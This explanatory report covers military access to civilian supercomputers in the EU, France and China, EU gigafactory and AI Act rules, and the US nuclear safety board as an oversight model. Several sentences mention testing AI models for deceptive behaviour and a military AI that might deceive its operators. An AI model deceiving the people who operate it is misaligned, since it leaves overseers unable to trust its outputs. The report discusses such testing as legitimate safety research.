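Europe's armed forces may soon use civilian supercomputers, whereas in the United States a civilian tester such as CAISI may need to use a defence agency's. EU law required the supercomputers shared by the EU and its member states to focus on civilian applications until January 2026, when national governments removed that requirement. The EU is also preparing to buy time on much larger private computing sites, called AI gigafactories, which may accept defence work. France, by contrast, already has separate computers for weapons designers, the armed forces and civilian scientists, although one organisation runs most of them.

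### The civilian rule of 2021

The EU and participating states fund and share supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* sets its rules. Article 16 originally provided that the use of these machines "shall focus on civilian applications". This rule covered all computing time on the machines, including the share that belonged to national governments.

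The EU's share of computing time on a machine depends on how much of the cost it pays, and both are capped at half for the most powerful machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The states that host a machine divide the rest of the time among themselves. EuroHPC's Governing Board, made up of the European Commission and the participating states, decides who can use the EU's share. Researchers normally apply with a project, which other scientists review. Users of the EU's share must follow open science practices when they share their results, except for small companies working on private innovations.

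The regulation never completely excluded defence work. It used "focus on" rather than the stronger "only", and one of its opening paragraphs accepted cybersecurity work that might have military uses. Article 17(9), which is still in force, also lets the EU request direct access in cases it considers essential for its "security and defence", and EuroHPC's executive director must grant it.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has a stricter rule that the research it funds must focus exclusively on civil applications. A university therefore can't use a Horizon grant to design a missile guidance system, whichever computer it uses. But the EU buys its supercomputers mainly with money from another programme, Digital Europe, so the Horizon rule applied to many of the projects on the machines but not to the machines themselves.

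### Two amendments in four weeks

The first of the two amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), makes its strongest statement about gigafactories and defence in a recital. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU regulation that give the reasons for it, and the articles that follow them are binding. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't create a right or a duty by itself.

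| Provision | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for expanding AI in defence technologies | Recital 4 | Not binding |
| Gigafactories are essential to critical industries, including defence | Recital 14 | Not binding |
| Digital Europe supports dual-use projects, meaning those with both civilian and military uses | Article 1(1) | Binding |
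| Digital Europe can fund the deployment and operation of gigafactories | Article 1(2) | Binding, but does not mention defence |
| Defence joins health, education and other public services that Digital Europe helps to adopt supercomputing and AI | Article 1(4) | Binding |
| One Horizon Europe scheme, for start-ups and other small companies, can support dual-use and some defence innovation | Article 2(2) | Binding, but leaves ordinary research grants civilian |

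The programme that pays for the machines can therefore support military uses, although the one that funds most university research still cannot. The binding articles do not reserve any part of a gigafactory for defence.

The second amendment, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), came four weeks later. It created the legal basis for gigafactories and rewrote Article 16 without the words about civilian applications. The remaining text gives priority to publicly funded research, public sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. A project financed by the European Defence Fund seems to qualify as publicly funded research, and a defence ministry's work could be a public sector application.

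None of the new recitals explains why the civilian rule was removed. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note prepared for ministers that November, lists the main changes governments had made to the Commission's proposal, and the civilian rule is not among them. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) presented the new law as a benefit for researchers, start-ups, industry and public authorities, without mentioning that a restriction on military work had been removed.

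The European Parliament had only an advisory role in this second amendment. The version it approved in *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) listed defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing power. It also warned that advanced AI might present "new societal risks" and referred to developing models "sustainably, safely and at scale". The governments' text omits the list of sectors and the warning, and keeps only "at scale" from the phrase about developing models. These passages were recitals, so they would not have required anyone to test a model, but they would have given the Governing Board a reason to consider safety when it writes access rules.

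### What the EU is buying

A gigafactory is meant to train and run very large AI models. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require each site to eventually have computing power equivalent to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 100,000 for the larger type of site. JUPITER, the most powerful of EuroHPC's existing machines for AI, has the equivalent of about 24,000.

EuroHPC plans to choose up to seven AI gigafactory sites, four medium and three large. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement. Bids for the large sites closed on December 3, 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bidders for medium sites have until February 4, 2027, because some governments needed longer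 to approve their budgets. No gigafactory has been selected yet, so it is uncertain how these rules will work in practice.

A gigafactory will belong to a consortium, usually of companies, which must raise the money to build and run it. EuroHPC estimates the investment at €4–5 billion or more per site. The EU and national governments will be customers who promise in advance to buy computing time for about five years. By contrast, EuroHPC owns or co-owns its existing supercomputers.

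### The arithmetic of control

The EU can pay at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and one or more states must contribute at least as much as the EU. Each contributor gets access time in proportion to its contribution.

The first phase of a large gigafactory would have the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips. The EU has set aside €200 million for each such site, and we assume that states match it exactly. For €200 million to stay within the 17% limit, the equipment must cost at least €1.18 billion (200 million divided by 0.17). If it costs €2 billion, the EU's share falls to 10%. The table converts these shares into chips.

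| Who holds the time | If equipment costs €1.18 billion | If equipment costs €2 billion | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17%, or 6,800 chips | 10%, or 4,000 chips | EuroHPC's Governing Board |
| Contributing states | 17%, or 6,800 chips | 10%, or 4,000 chips | Each state, for its own part |
| Consortium and its customers | 66%, or 26,400 chips | 80%, or 32,000 chips | The consortium, through its contracts |

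The actual shares will differ somewhat, because the public buyers are paying for support and software as well as chips. States may also contribute more than the EU does. But EuroHPC JU's guidance, issued before the call, described a 17% ceiling for the states too, which would leave the consortium with about two-thirds or more.

Article 12b(14) of the new law lets the Governing Board write special access rules for "projects and activities related to security". Those rules would cover only the first row of the table. The Commission holds half of the votes on them, and they also need the support of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of those states' population. Either the Commission or a large enough group of governments can therefore block a rule. The Board may not have written any such rules yet. None of the decisions posted on EuroHPC JU's *Documents*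 page between late July and late November 2026 has a title about access for security projects.

A government can use its own share of a gigafactory to give its armed forces computing time without waiting for the Board. The guidance lets states "manage, allocate and use" the computing power they receive. If that share is too small, a defence ministry or weapons manufacturer can buy time from the consortium.

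The EU's share could also attract the military because it is free for bodies "governed by public law", which include public universities and probably military research institutes. If both apply for the same hours, the Board's rules will determine who gets them. The Board must check whether some types of user are getting far less time than they need and correct any serious imbalance, but the law doesn't list defence and civilian users as separate types.

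### The power to say no

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay for that site. Article 12b(18) requires the consortium to get its approval before doing any of three things:

- signing an access agreement with an organisation from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests
- substantially changing the gigafactory's ownership, control or finances in a way that affects the public funders
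- significantly changing its strategic purpose

The governance body can veto foreign influence and changes of strategic purpose, but not individual uses. It could, for example, stop an American cloud company from renting a third of a gigafactory and letting the Pentagon use part of it. If a French missile manufacturer rented the same third, the consortium would have to screen it as a user but would probably not need the body's approval, unless so much defence work counted as a new strategic purpose. The law doesn't define how much defence work would count as one.

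The body will also monitor what types of users a gigafactory has and how the consortium screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it can suggest further measures. The site's operator must send the Governing Board an annual report, but it covers only the EU's share of the computing time, the 10% used by researchers, so the Board could know very little about how the other 90% is used.

EuroHPC JU allows cloud companies to rent gigafactory capacity and run their own services on it with "operational autonomy". These services may be exempt from the rules that keep a gigafactory under European control, though the consortium must still ensure that all final users are screened. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers big enough to make these sites profitable will probably include the American companies whose dominance the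 EU hopes to reduce. Those companies would then make many of the day-to-day rules. The concern is reasonable, although bidders must also present a plan to widen their customer base within Europe.

### Protecting and testing models at a gigafactory

The tender specifications allow dual-use work if the consortium and the user add stronger digital and physical security. Classified information is outside the scope of this work, and sites do not have to be able to handle it. A ministry could therefore use a gigafactory to train a model on unclassified satellite images, but would normally need another computer to add secret ones. The specifications do not clearly forbid a consortium from building a partition for classified work at its own expense.

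For model weights, the specifications focus mostly on preventing foreign governments from obtaining data through their own laws. The operator must keep operational data in the EU, and staff from the operator or the lead company must administer the core systems from there. These rules would help if an American court ordered a supplier to hand over files, but they do less against hackers and dishonest administrators, the main concern of RAND's security levels. The specifications also require cybersecurity measures against unauthorised access, but a customer with a valuable unreleased model would want to know which attackers the site could stop.

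The 2026 regulation has no rule on who may test models trained at a gigafactory. A company that rents time there can decide whether outsiders may examine its model, subject to other applicable law. Keeping classified data off these sites removes one obstacle to publishing results, but a contract can keep them confidential just as effectively.

Article 12b(11) is the most promising provision for independent safety research. It allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects, chosen through a competition, that develop advanced open models. The developers must make those models widely available to scientists, businesses and public authorities. If they release the weights, a safety team could study a model's internal activity on another computer without the gigafactory's permission. Armed forces, including those of other countries, could also use the weights.

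### The AI Act's military exclusion

Gigafactory projects must comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. But Article 2(3) of the act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. According to the act's recitals, the exclusion is justified because national security is the responsibility of each member state and because international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

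The AI Act's military exemption covers only AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that trains a general-purpose model at a gigafactory and sells it to hospitals, banks and a defence ministry must therefore still comply with the act. It must document the model, and if the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

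The act does not cover the ministry's own use. If the model gives an officer false information about a target, the act does not require the ministry to report it. If the ministry retrains its copy solely for military use, nobody has to repeat the company's tests on the new version. If the ministry later lends that version to the police for ordinary crime, the act would apply to that use, and the police would have to ensure that the system complied.

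| Use of the model | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it to both civilian and military customers | Yes, to the company |
| A hospital uses it | Yes |
| The defence ministry uses it only for military work | No, for that use |
| The ministry retrains it only for military work | No, for the retrained system |
| The police use the retrained version | Yes |

A model with civilian customers may therefore undergo more safety testing than one built only for an army, even though a mistake by the army's model could be more dangerous. Armed forces that buy a commercial model benefit from the company's tests. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of very capable models should assess, so testing under the code includes some alignment evaluation. But, as at Los Alamos, the company's tests can't show how the model behaves in secret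 work.

The act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A physics model and a targeting model trained on the same EuroHPC machine could therefore both fall outside the law, the first as research and the second as military AI. If EuroHPC wanted models on its machines tested for deceptive behaviour, it would have to require this in its access conditions. Its Governing Board can set those conditions for the EU's share of computing time.

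### Universities and governments disagree about dual-use research

In January 2024 the European Commission proposed three ways to support dual-use research: keep civilian and defence programmes separate but improve the links between them, drop the civilian-only rule in parts of Horizon Europe's successor, or create a new programme for dual-use work. University associations generally preferred the first. They worried about losing foreign partners, having to restrict publication, and losing basic science funding to military priorities.

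Opponents of separating civilian and defence research argue that the division is artificial and expensive. The same AI method can detect both tumours and tanks, so two programmes may fund the same work. The Commission and many governments have become more willing to combine civilian and defence research since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Regulation 2025/2653 cites the war as a reason for urgency, but describes its changes to Horizon Europe as a targeted exception that does not prejudge negotiations over the next EU budget, which begins in 2028.

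In Germany, dozens of universities have adopted a "civil clause", a commitment to do research only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bans such clauses and allows the armed forces to use the results of university research. Researchers there can still decline to work on military projects, but a university can't rule out such work for all its scientists.

The new law partly supports the universities' worry about foreign partners. In it, the European Parliament and Council of the EU allow Digital Europe to exclude two groups from dual-use projects: organisations from associated countries outside the EU, and European organisations under foreign control. These limits can also cover the use of any computing capacity the project funds. They must be proportionate and strictly necessary, but a university that accepts dual-use money for a computer may still find that some of its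 usual partners can't use it. AI safety research would be particularly affected because many of its leading groups are in Britain and the United States.

A civil clause can also hinder safety research. A university that refuses all military work could end up refusing to check whether a military AI system deceives its operators. Most supporters of these clauses are probably thinking of weapons development, so a university could keep its clause but exempt safety tests that it is free to publish.

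### France's separate machines

France's Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) is a public research body whose military applications division designs the country's nuclear warheads. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and has since relied on simulations, which the division runs on classified supercomputers at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The CEA also runs the Très Grand Centre de calcul, a computing centre for academic and industrial users, next to that closed site.

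The arrangement resembles the twin machines at Livermore, except that the civilian computers have different owners. One of them, Joliot-Curie, belongs to GENCI, a company that provides computing time to scientists and is owned by the French state and research institutions. The planned European supercomputer Alice Recoque will belong to EuroHPC. GENCI leads the group of countries hosting it, and the CEA will run it.

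The French armed forces ministry has its own classified supercomputer for military AI, called Asgard. In October 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then defence minister, announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange would supply it. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs the machine at Mont-Valérien, a fort on the western edge of Paris. Lecornu said it would have no internet connection and that French citizens with security clearances would maintain it.

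| Machine | Owner | Operator | How users get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA's weapons computers | CEA | CEA's military applications division | Clearance and need to know |
| Joliot-Curie | GENCI | CEA | Scientific review of a project, then an account at the centre |
| Alice Recoque (planned) | EuroHPC | CEA | Through EuroHPC for the EU's time, or the host countries for theirs |
| Asgard | Armed forces ministry | AMIAD | Clearance and need to know |

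France has computers for both kinds of secret work, so it has less reason to take a civilian machine from its users, as Los Alamos did with Venado. The end of EuroHPC's civilian-only rule may therefore matter less to the French armed forces than to those of a smaller country with no military supercomputer. French defence companies could still find the European machines useful for unclassified work. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France plans to put €100 million into gigafactories, the same amount as the EU's first payment to one medium site.

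The CEA's role on both sides benefits civilian users, who get engineers who have worked on some of the most demanding machines in the country. It also means that an organisation with a weapons programme manages accounts and security on a civilian European computer. However, EuroHPC and the host countries choose the research projects, not the CEA, so a university team that wanted to test an AI model for deception on Alice Recoque would not have to convince the weapons designers of the project's value.

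The team could start with a model from Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of some of its models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its staff, and public bodies including the CEA, access to Mistral's models. If the ministry uses one of the published models without retraining it, and discloses which one, researchers could examine the same weights on a civilian machine.

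## China's national supercomputing centres and its military university

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built the Tianhe supercomputers that civilian centres in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou run for scientists, companies and government. In 2015 the United States restricted exports to all three centres because it believed that Tianhe machines were being used for nuclear weapons work. The restrictions applied to each centre as a whole, so they also affected people who used it for drug design or climate research.

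### Who runs a centre

NUDT, in the southern city of Changsha, began in 1953 as an army engineering academy. It is affiliated with the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, according to MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology*. It built China's first supercomputer in 1983, and its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest in 2010 and 2013, as Tsay (2013) recounts in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*.

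China's science ministry approved the first national supercomputing centre, in Tianjin, in May 2009. By 2019 there were six, according to Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019). The Changsha centre is at Hunan University, which started it with a Tianhe-1 from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

The provincial government, the city government, NUDT and the civilian Sun Yat-sen University, whose campus houses the Guangzhou centre, set it up with the ministry's support. Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center* lists the four as founders, and MDWiki's *National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou* lists them as operators. Neither identifies the machine's legal owner. NUDT, a military university, therefore helps to run the centre as well as having developed and supplied its computer. At Illinois in 1970, by contrast,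 a civilian university was developing the machine and the military was paying for it.

Tianhe-2 reportedly cost 2.4 billion yuan, then about $390 million. Tsay traces much of the funding for such projects to a science ministry research programme, whose money local governments matched. Tsay does not mention money from the defence budget, but the armed forces in effect contributed NUDT's engineers.

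Local governments want local companies to benefit from the centres. The Tianjin centre's simulation service has worked for more than 100 larger companies in fields such as cars, energy and aerospace, according to *National SuperComputer Center Tianhe Simulation Cloud Platform 3.0 Launched* (2021), published by TEDA, the development zone where the centre is based.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of developing military and civilian technology together, so that each side can use the other's research, factories and staff. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015.

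Chinese descriptions of the centres present this sharing as good for the economy. TEDA credits the Tianjin centre with building an industrial cluster "integrating military and civilian", and mentions a base for start-ups alongside it. According to Tsay's summary, the research programme behind Tianhe-2 aimed to serve China's "industrial and strategic sectors". It funded software in eight areas, including spacecraft design and the simulation of nuclear fusion and fission, as well as new drugs and animation. None of these documents gives the armed forces' share of the computing time.

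Outside analysts put more weight on the military benefit. Janes' *US adds Chinese supercomputing groups to its Entity List* describes the policy as a way for China to modernise its armed forces. Both descriptions can be accurate. The EU now also supports dual-use projects, and US weapons laboratories share machines with universities. But China's policy of mixing the military and civilian sectors makes it hard for a Chinese centre to convince a foreign supplier that it is purely civilian.

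### The US restrictions

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with US goods, software or technology. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting, or may act, against US interests. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

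The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has published at least three rules on the centres and NUDT: *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

| Rule | Who it covers | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT used US parts in Tianhe machines "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" |
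| June 2019 | NUDT, under a second name and at four more addresses | The 2015 grounds, plus "military simulation activities"; NUDT had bought US items under the second name |
| April 2021 | The centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip organisations | They support China's military, its modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction |

By April 2021 the list included all six centres that Xinhua had counted in 2019, as well as Zhengzhou. In 2015 officials promised to consider each licence application for the listed centres on its merits, but for the centres added in 2021 they start from a presumption of refusal.

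### The evidence for weapons work

The 2015 rule makes the nuclear accusation in one sentence, without evidence. The 2021 rule is even vaguer, because its "and/or" leaves unclear whether the US government suspects the Jinan centre of nuclear weapons work or only of having a military customer. The government may have good intelligence that it can't publish without exposing a source. It gave firmer grounds in 2019 for Sugon, a Chinese computer maker that had publicly acknowledged military customers.

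There is little independent evidence from before the first listing. Tsay, whose research the US Army partly funded, wrote in 2013 that Tianhe-1A was "purportedly" in military use, and inferred from NUDT's role that Tianhe-2 might be too. This suspicion was reasonable but not specific to nuclear weapons.

Lu Yutong, then Tianhe-2's deputy chief designer at NUDT, rejected the accusation in Scientific Computing World's *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer*. Lu described the work done on Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, as basic science and said, "I don't think we should have secret work". Yet one of the projects Lu presented at a conference that month simulated combustion in a scramjet, an engine for flying at several times the speed of sound. Scramjets can power missiles, so even open research on them can be useful to an army.

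Xinhua's *China slams U.S. for adding seven Chinese supercomputing entities to "entity list"* (2021) reports that after the 2021 listing, Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security to preserve its "monopoly and hegemony" in technology. His complaint is about American motives, and it could be justified even if the centres do military work. The United States simulates nuclear weapons on its own supercomputers, and it objected to American parts helping China do the same. The department that owns the American machines has a seat on the committee.

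### What happened to civilian users

The restrictions affected the centre in Guangzhou before the public knew of them. Tianhe-2 relied on Intel's Xeon Phi co-processors, which had been unstable, and Intel's engineers were helping to fix them. Lu recalled that around the end of September 2014, Intel told the centre, "We have to stop now".

NUDT was about to upgrade the machine from 55 to 100 petaflops and had already received enough of Intel's main processors. Without the new co-processors, it had to adapt a chip of its own and write a compiler, a mathematics library and other software for it. Lu expected a delay of about a year. The replacement took about two years to design and build, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). The machine's users all had to wait for the extra capacity, and any who had tuned programs to Intel's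 co-processors presumably had to rework them.

The licence requirement applies to whatever the centre receives, so a geneticist in Guangzhou could not avoid it by proving that the research was harmless. One of the addresses listed for the Zhengzhou centre is a room in a university's Institute of Drug Research.

The United States probably could not have drawn the rule more narrowly, because the same processor in a shared machine can be used for both drug research and warhead design. A separate partition for civilians would have reassured the US government only if someone it trusted could inspect the boundary, which a weapons programme would be unlikely to allow. Entirely separate machines, like those in France, are easier to justify to a supplier.

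Foreign collaboration became more awkward but did not end. In May 2014 Britain and China had signed a memorandum giving the Hartree Centre, a British computing centre, access to Tianhe-2, though it is unclear how much Hartree used the machine. In 2015 Lu was still inviting European researchers to work on Tianhe-2 with Chinese partners. In 2017 about 160 people attended a conference that NUDT organised at the Guangzhou centre, according to the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra, quoted by HPCwire.

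The Entity List restricts exports and does not stop scientists from meeting, but sharing unpublished software can count as an export. An American team that wanted to run its own unpublished safety tests on an AI model at Guangzhou would therefore probably need a licence.

Chinese engineers had reason to see Intel as a supplier that might withhold critical technology, much as the Pentagon came to see Anthropic. Lu said in 2015 that NUDT's next system would use a Chinese main processor. China also became more secretive. In 2023, after years of US controls, it stopped submitting machines to the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

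In June 2026 China returned to the TOP500 ranking in first place with LineShine, a machine at the Shenzhen centre. The United States had listed the centre five years earlier. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops and kept its lead over Livermore's El Capitan in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine's chief designer is Lu, now at a civilian university, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026).

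LineShine has no advanced AI chips, probably because US export controls still cover the tools for making them. The controls therefore seem to have held China back more in AI than in conventional high-precision simulation. This is odd, because the restrictions began with nuclear weapons, whose designers depend on that kind of simulation.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On February 6, 2026, an anonymous account called FlamingChina posted sample files on Telegram and offered to sell 10 petabytes of data from the Tianjin centre. CNN could not verify the claim, but Yee reported in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that experts who had looked at the sample initially judged it genuine. One of them, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne, said the files were what one would expect from such a centre. Another, Marc Hofer, writes the blog NetAskari, so the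 blog's findings and CNN's are not fully independent.

The sample was a few gigabytes, according to NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets*. That is less than a millionth of the alleged total. The sample included user credentials, pictures of the system's directories, radar data and a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting bomb. The report came with simulated targets, including an aircraft carrier and a type of American-made rocket launcher that Taiwan has bought. It was marked secret for ten years. The Chinese word used in the marking denotes the lowest of the country's three grades of state secret, so the sample does not support claims of "highly classified" documents.

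The claimed total of 10 petabytes is much more doubtful. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes a malware archivist, Vx-underground, who had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing that much data would cost at least $43,000 a month. Someone claiming to be the hacker told Hofer that the copying took six months, which would require an average of about 5 gigabits per second. Cary pointed out that spreading the data across many receiving computers makes a theft harder to notice. Even so, a limit on the total data leaving the site, like the one RAND recommends for model weights, would have prevented a theft on this scale.

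If the sample is genuine, it is better public evidence of military work at Tianjin than anything in the US rules, though it points to conventional rather than nuclear weapons.

It also suggests that the barriers between the centre's users were weak. The centre has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. FlamingChina claimed to have data linked to NUDT, to a military aircraft maker and to the company that builds China's airliners. NetAskari's follow-up, *NSCC hack*, reports that the supposed hacker described getting in through a compromised VPN domain controller, a server that checks the logins of people connecting from outside. An intruder who controls such a server may be able to pose as any user, in which case separate accounts would not protect users' data. Hofer could not confirm this account, which came from someone with data to sell, and had earlier suspected an insider.

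### Rules for users and AI models

Sun Yat-sen University and TEDA describe the centres to promote them, and do not explain how staff vet users or keep users' files separate. The centres may well have detailed rules that they publish elsewhere or keep internal. Lu's invitation to Europeans implies that a foreign scientist needs a Chinese partner, much as an outsider at Livermore needs a host.

China's law on state secrets forbids connecting a computer that handles secrets to the internet. If the bomb report really came from a machine that outsiders could reach through a VPN, somebody probably broke that rule, perhaps a client who stored the file in the wrong place. The centre might have a properly isolated partition that the thief never reached.

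AI is a growing part of the centres' work. According to TEDA, a regional network based on the Tianjin centre will combine exascale computing with "intelligent computing", the usual Chinese term for AI capacity. Neither TEDA nor Sun Yat-sen University mentions safety tests of AI models at the centres, though staff or clients may run them privately. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not necessarily require any, because they cover services offered to the public and exempt models that an institution develops only for its own use. That exemption would presumably cover a military laboratory's model.

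Outsiders can test a published Chinese model such as DeepSeek's without an account at any of the centres, but they could not test a version that NUDT had retrained for military work.

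## The safety board that oversees US defence nuclear sites

Outsiders cannot test AI models on classified machines, whether in China or at Los Alamos, but the US government lets outsiders review the safety of other secret work. Since 1989 a small civilian agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), has sent experts with security clearances into the nuclear weapons sites and published many of their findings. It deals with plutonium and ageing buildings, not AI, and it cannot give anyone orders. In 2026 AI companies began letting outside assessors work in their offices, a private version of this arrangement.

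### Why Congress created the board

For most of the Cold War, the agency that produced US nuclear weapons also decided whether its own plants were safe. A separate commission began regulating commercial nuclear power in 1975, but it had no authority over the weapons plants. The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited those plants two years later and also regulated itself. Concern about the plants' safety grew after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 1988, safety problems led DOE to shut down the last working reactors at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, which made material for warheads.

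That September, Congress created the board through a defence authorisation act. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a DOE presentation, attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The law still describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the sites. Congress could have put them under the commercial nuclear regulator, an outside agency that could then have stopped warhead production, but it left DOE in charge and gave the board the job of critiquing the department's safety work.

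### What the board can and cannot do

The board has five seats. The president nominates civilian experts in nuclear safety, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to the DNFSB. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that in 2018 the board had about 100 full-time employees, including eight resident inspectors who worked permanently at five DOE sites.

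The board's staff hold security clearances, so they can read the safety analysis for a secret process and question the people who run it. The law lets the board decide which sites, people and documents it needs access to, so a laboratory does not decide whether the board's staff have a need to know. An AI safety researcher at a weapons laboratory has no similar right to decide what access they need.

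When the board finds a serious problem, it can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which it describes as its primary product. The board publishes the recommendation, apart from any classified passages, and the Secretary must publicly accept or reject it. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can repeat or revise it. The Secretary then makes a final decision and reports it to Congress. The board also takes safety complaints from the public and from DOE employees and contractors, who do not have to persuade a manager first.

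The board can't fine a contractor or close a building. The Secretary of Energy can reject its advice, or accept it and then take years to act.

### Corroding fuel at Hanford

When DOE stopped producing plutonium at the end of the Cold War, it left spent reactor fuel and plutonium solutions in places suitable only for short-term storage. One was the K-East Basin at Hanford in Washington state, a pool near the Columbia River where old fuel was corroding. In Recommendation 94-1, issued in May 1994, the board told DOE to speed up its plans to put the fuel into stable storage.

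Secretary Hazel O'Leary accepted the recommendation that August, and DOE wrote a plan. The work then fell behind, and in January 2000 the board issued another recommendation about the leftover materials. Contractors started removing fuel from Hanford's two K Basins that December and finished in October 2004.

The board could not make DOE move faster, but it kept a public record of DOE's promises and raised the matter again when DOE was late. DOE had also agreed deadlines with Washington state and the US Environmental Protection Agency, so the board does not deserve all the credit. Ten years was a long time to leave fuel corroding beside a river, and it would be far too long to leave a safety problem in an AI model, which its developer may replace within months.

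### The order that narrowed its access

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which set out how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. DOE had consulted neither the board nor the public, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *Everything That’s Happened with DOE Order 140.1 So Far* (2018).

A submission that the DNFSB received that year quotes the parts of the order that caused the most trouble. The order did not apply to facilities in the lower hazard categories, although the board could ask to see DOE's reasons for putting a facility in one. It also defined public health and safety as that of people beyond the site boundary, which, read strictly, excluded the workers, who are closest to the plutonium.

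At a hearing in 2018, DOE's deputy secretary, Dan Brouillette, read out a statement and left without taking the board's questions. None of the board's members shared his interpretation of the order. Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings* (2018) reports that in September they told DOE and four congressional committees that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish the authority granted by Congress". The following April, the board's chair still hoped DOE would "fix" the order in its one-year review, according to Leone's *DNFSB Chair Hopes DOE Will ‘Fix’ Order Limiting Board Oversight* (2019).

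Congress acted before DOE replaced the order in June 2020. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 required the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" and stated that the board's mission covers employees and contractors at the sites. In October 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the original order had restricted access in ways that the law did not. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) recommended a written agreement between DOE and the board. According to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020), concerns about access remained under the new order.

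DOE narrowed the board's legal right of access through a document DOE wrote itself, which stayed in force for two years. The board regained its access because it could point to a statute and complain to the committees that control DOE's budget. Assessors who work under contract with an AI company have no such statute to cite and no such committees to complain to.

### A board with one member

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that earlier reviews had found the board becoming less effective, largely because of "dysfunctional relationships" among its members. The agency has since dealt with most of the problems those reviews identified.

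Vacancies have done more damage, because the board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, regained it when Patricia Lee joined in 2024, and lost it again when Joyce Connery retired in January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) and the board's press releases. Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left in October 2025 at the end of his second term. Lee then became the only member, and her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

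Board members used to be able to stay on until a successor arrived. The 2020 defence act, which restored the board's access, also stopped this in most cases, as GAO points out. That made it easier for the board to run out of members.

After a year without a quorum, the board can offer "only nonbinding advice", according to a GAO assessment quoted by The Spokesman-Review. The board reached that point in January 2026, and as of April its list of press releases showed no new member.

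The board's recommendations were never binding, but the Secretary had to answer them in public. Ordinary advice carries no such duty.

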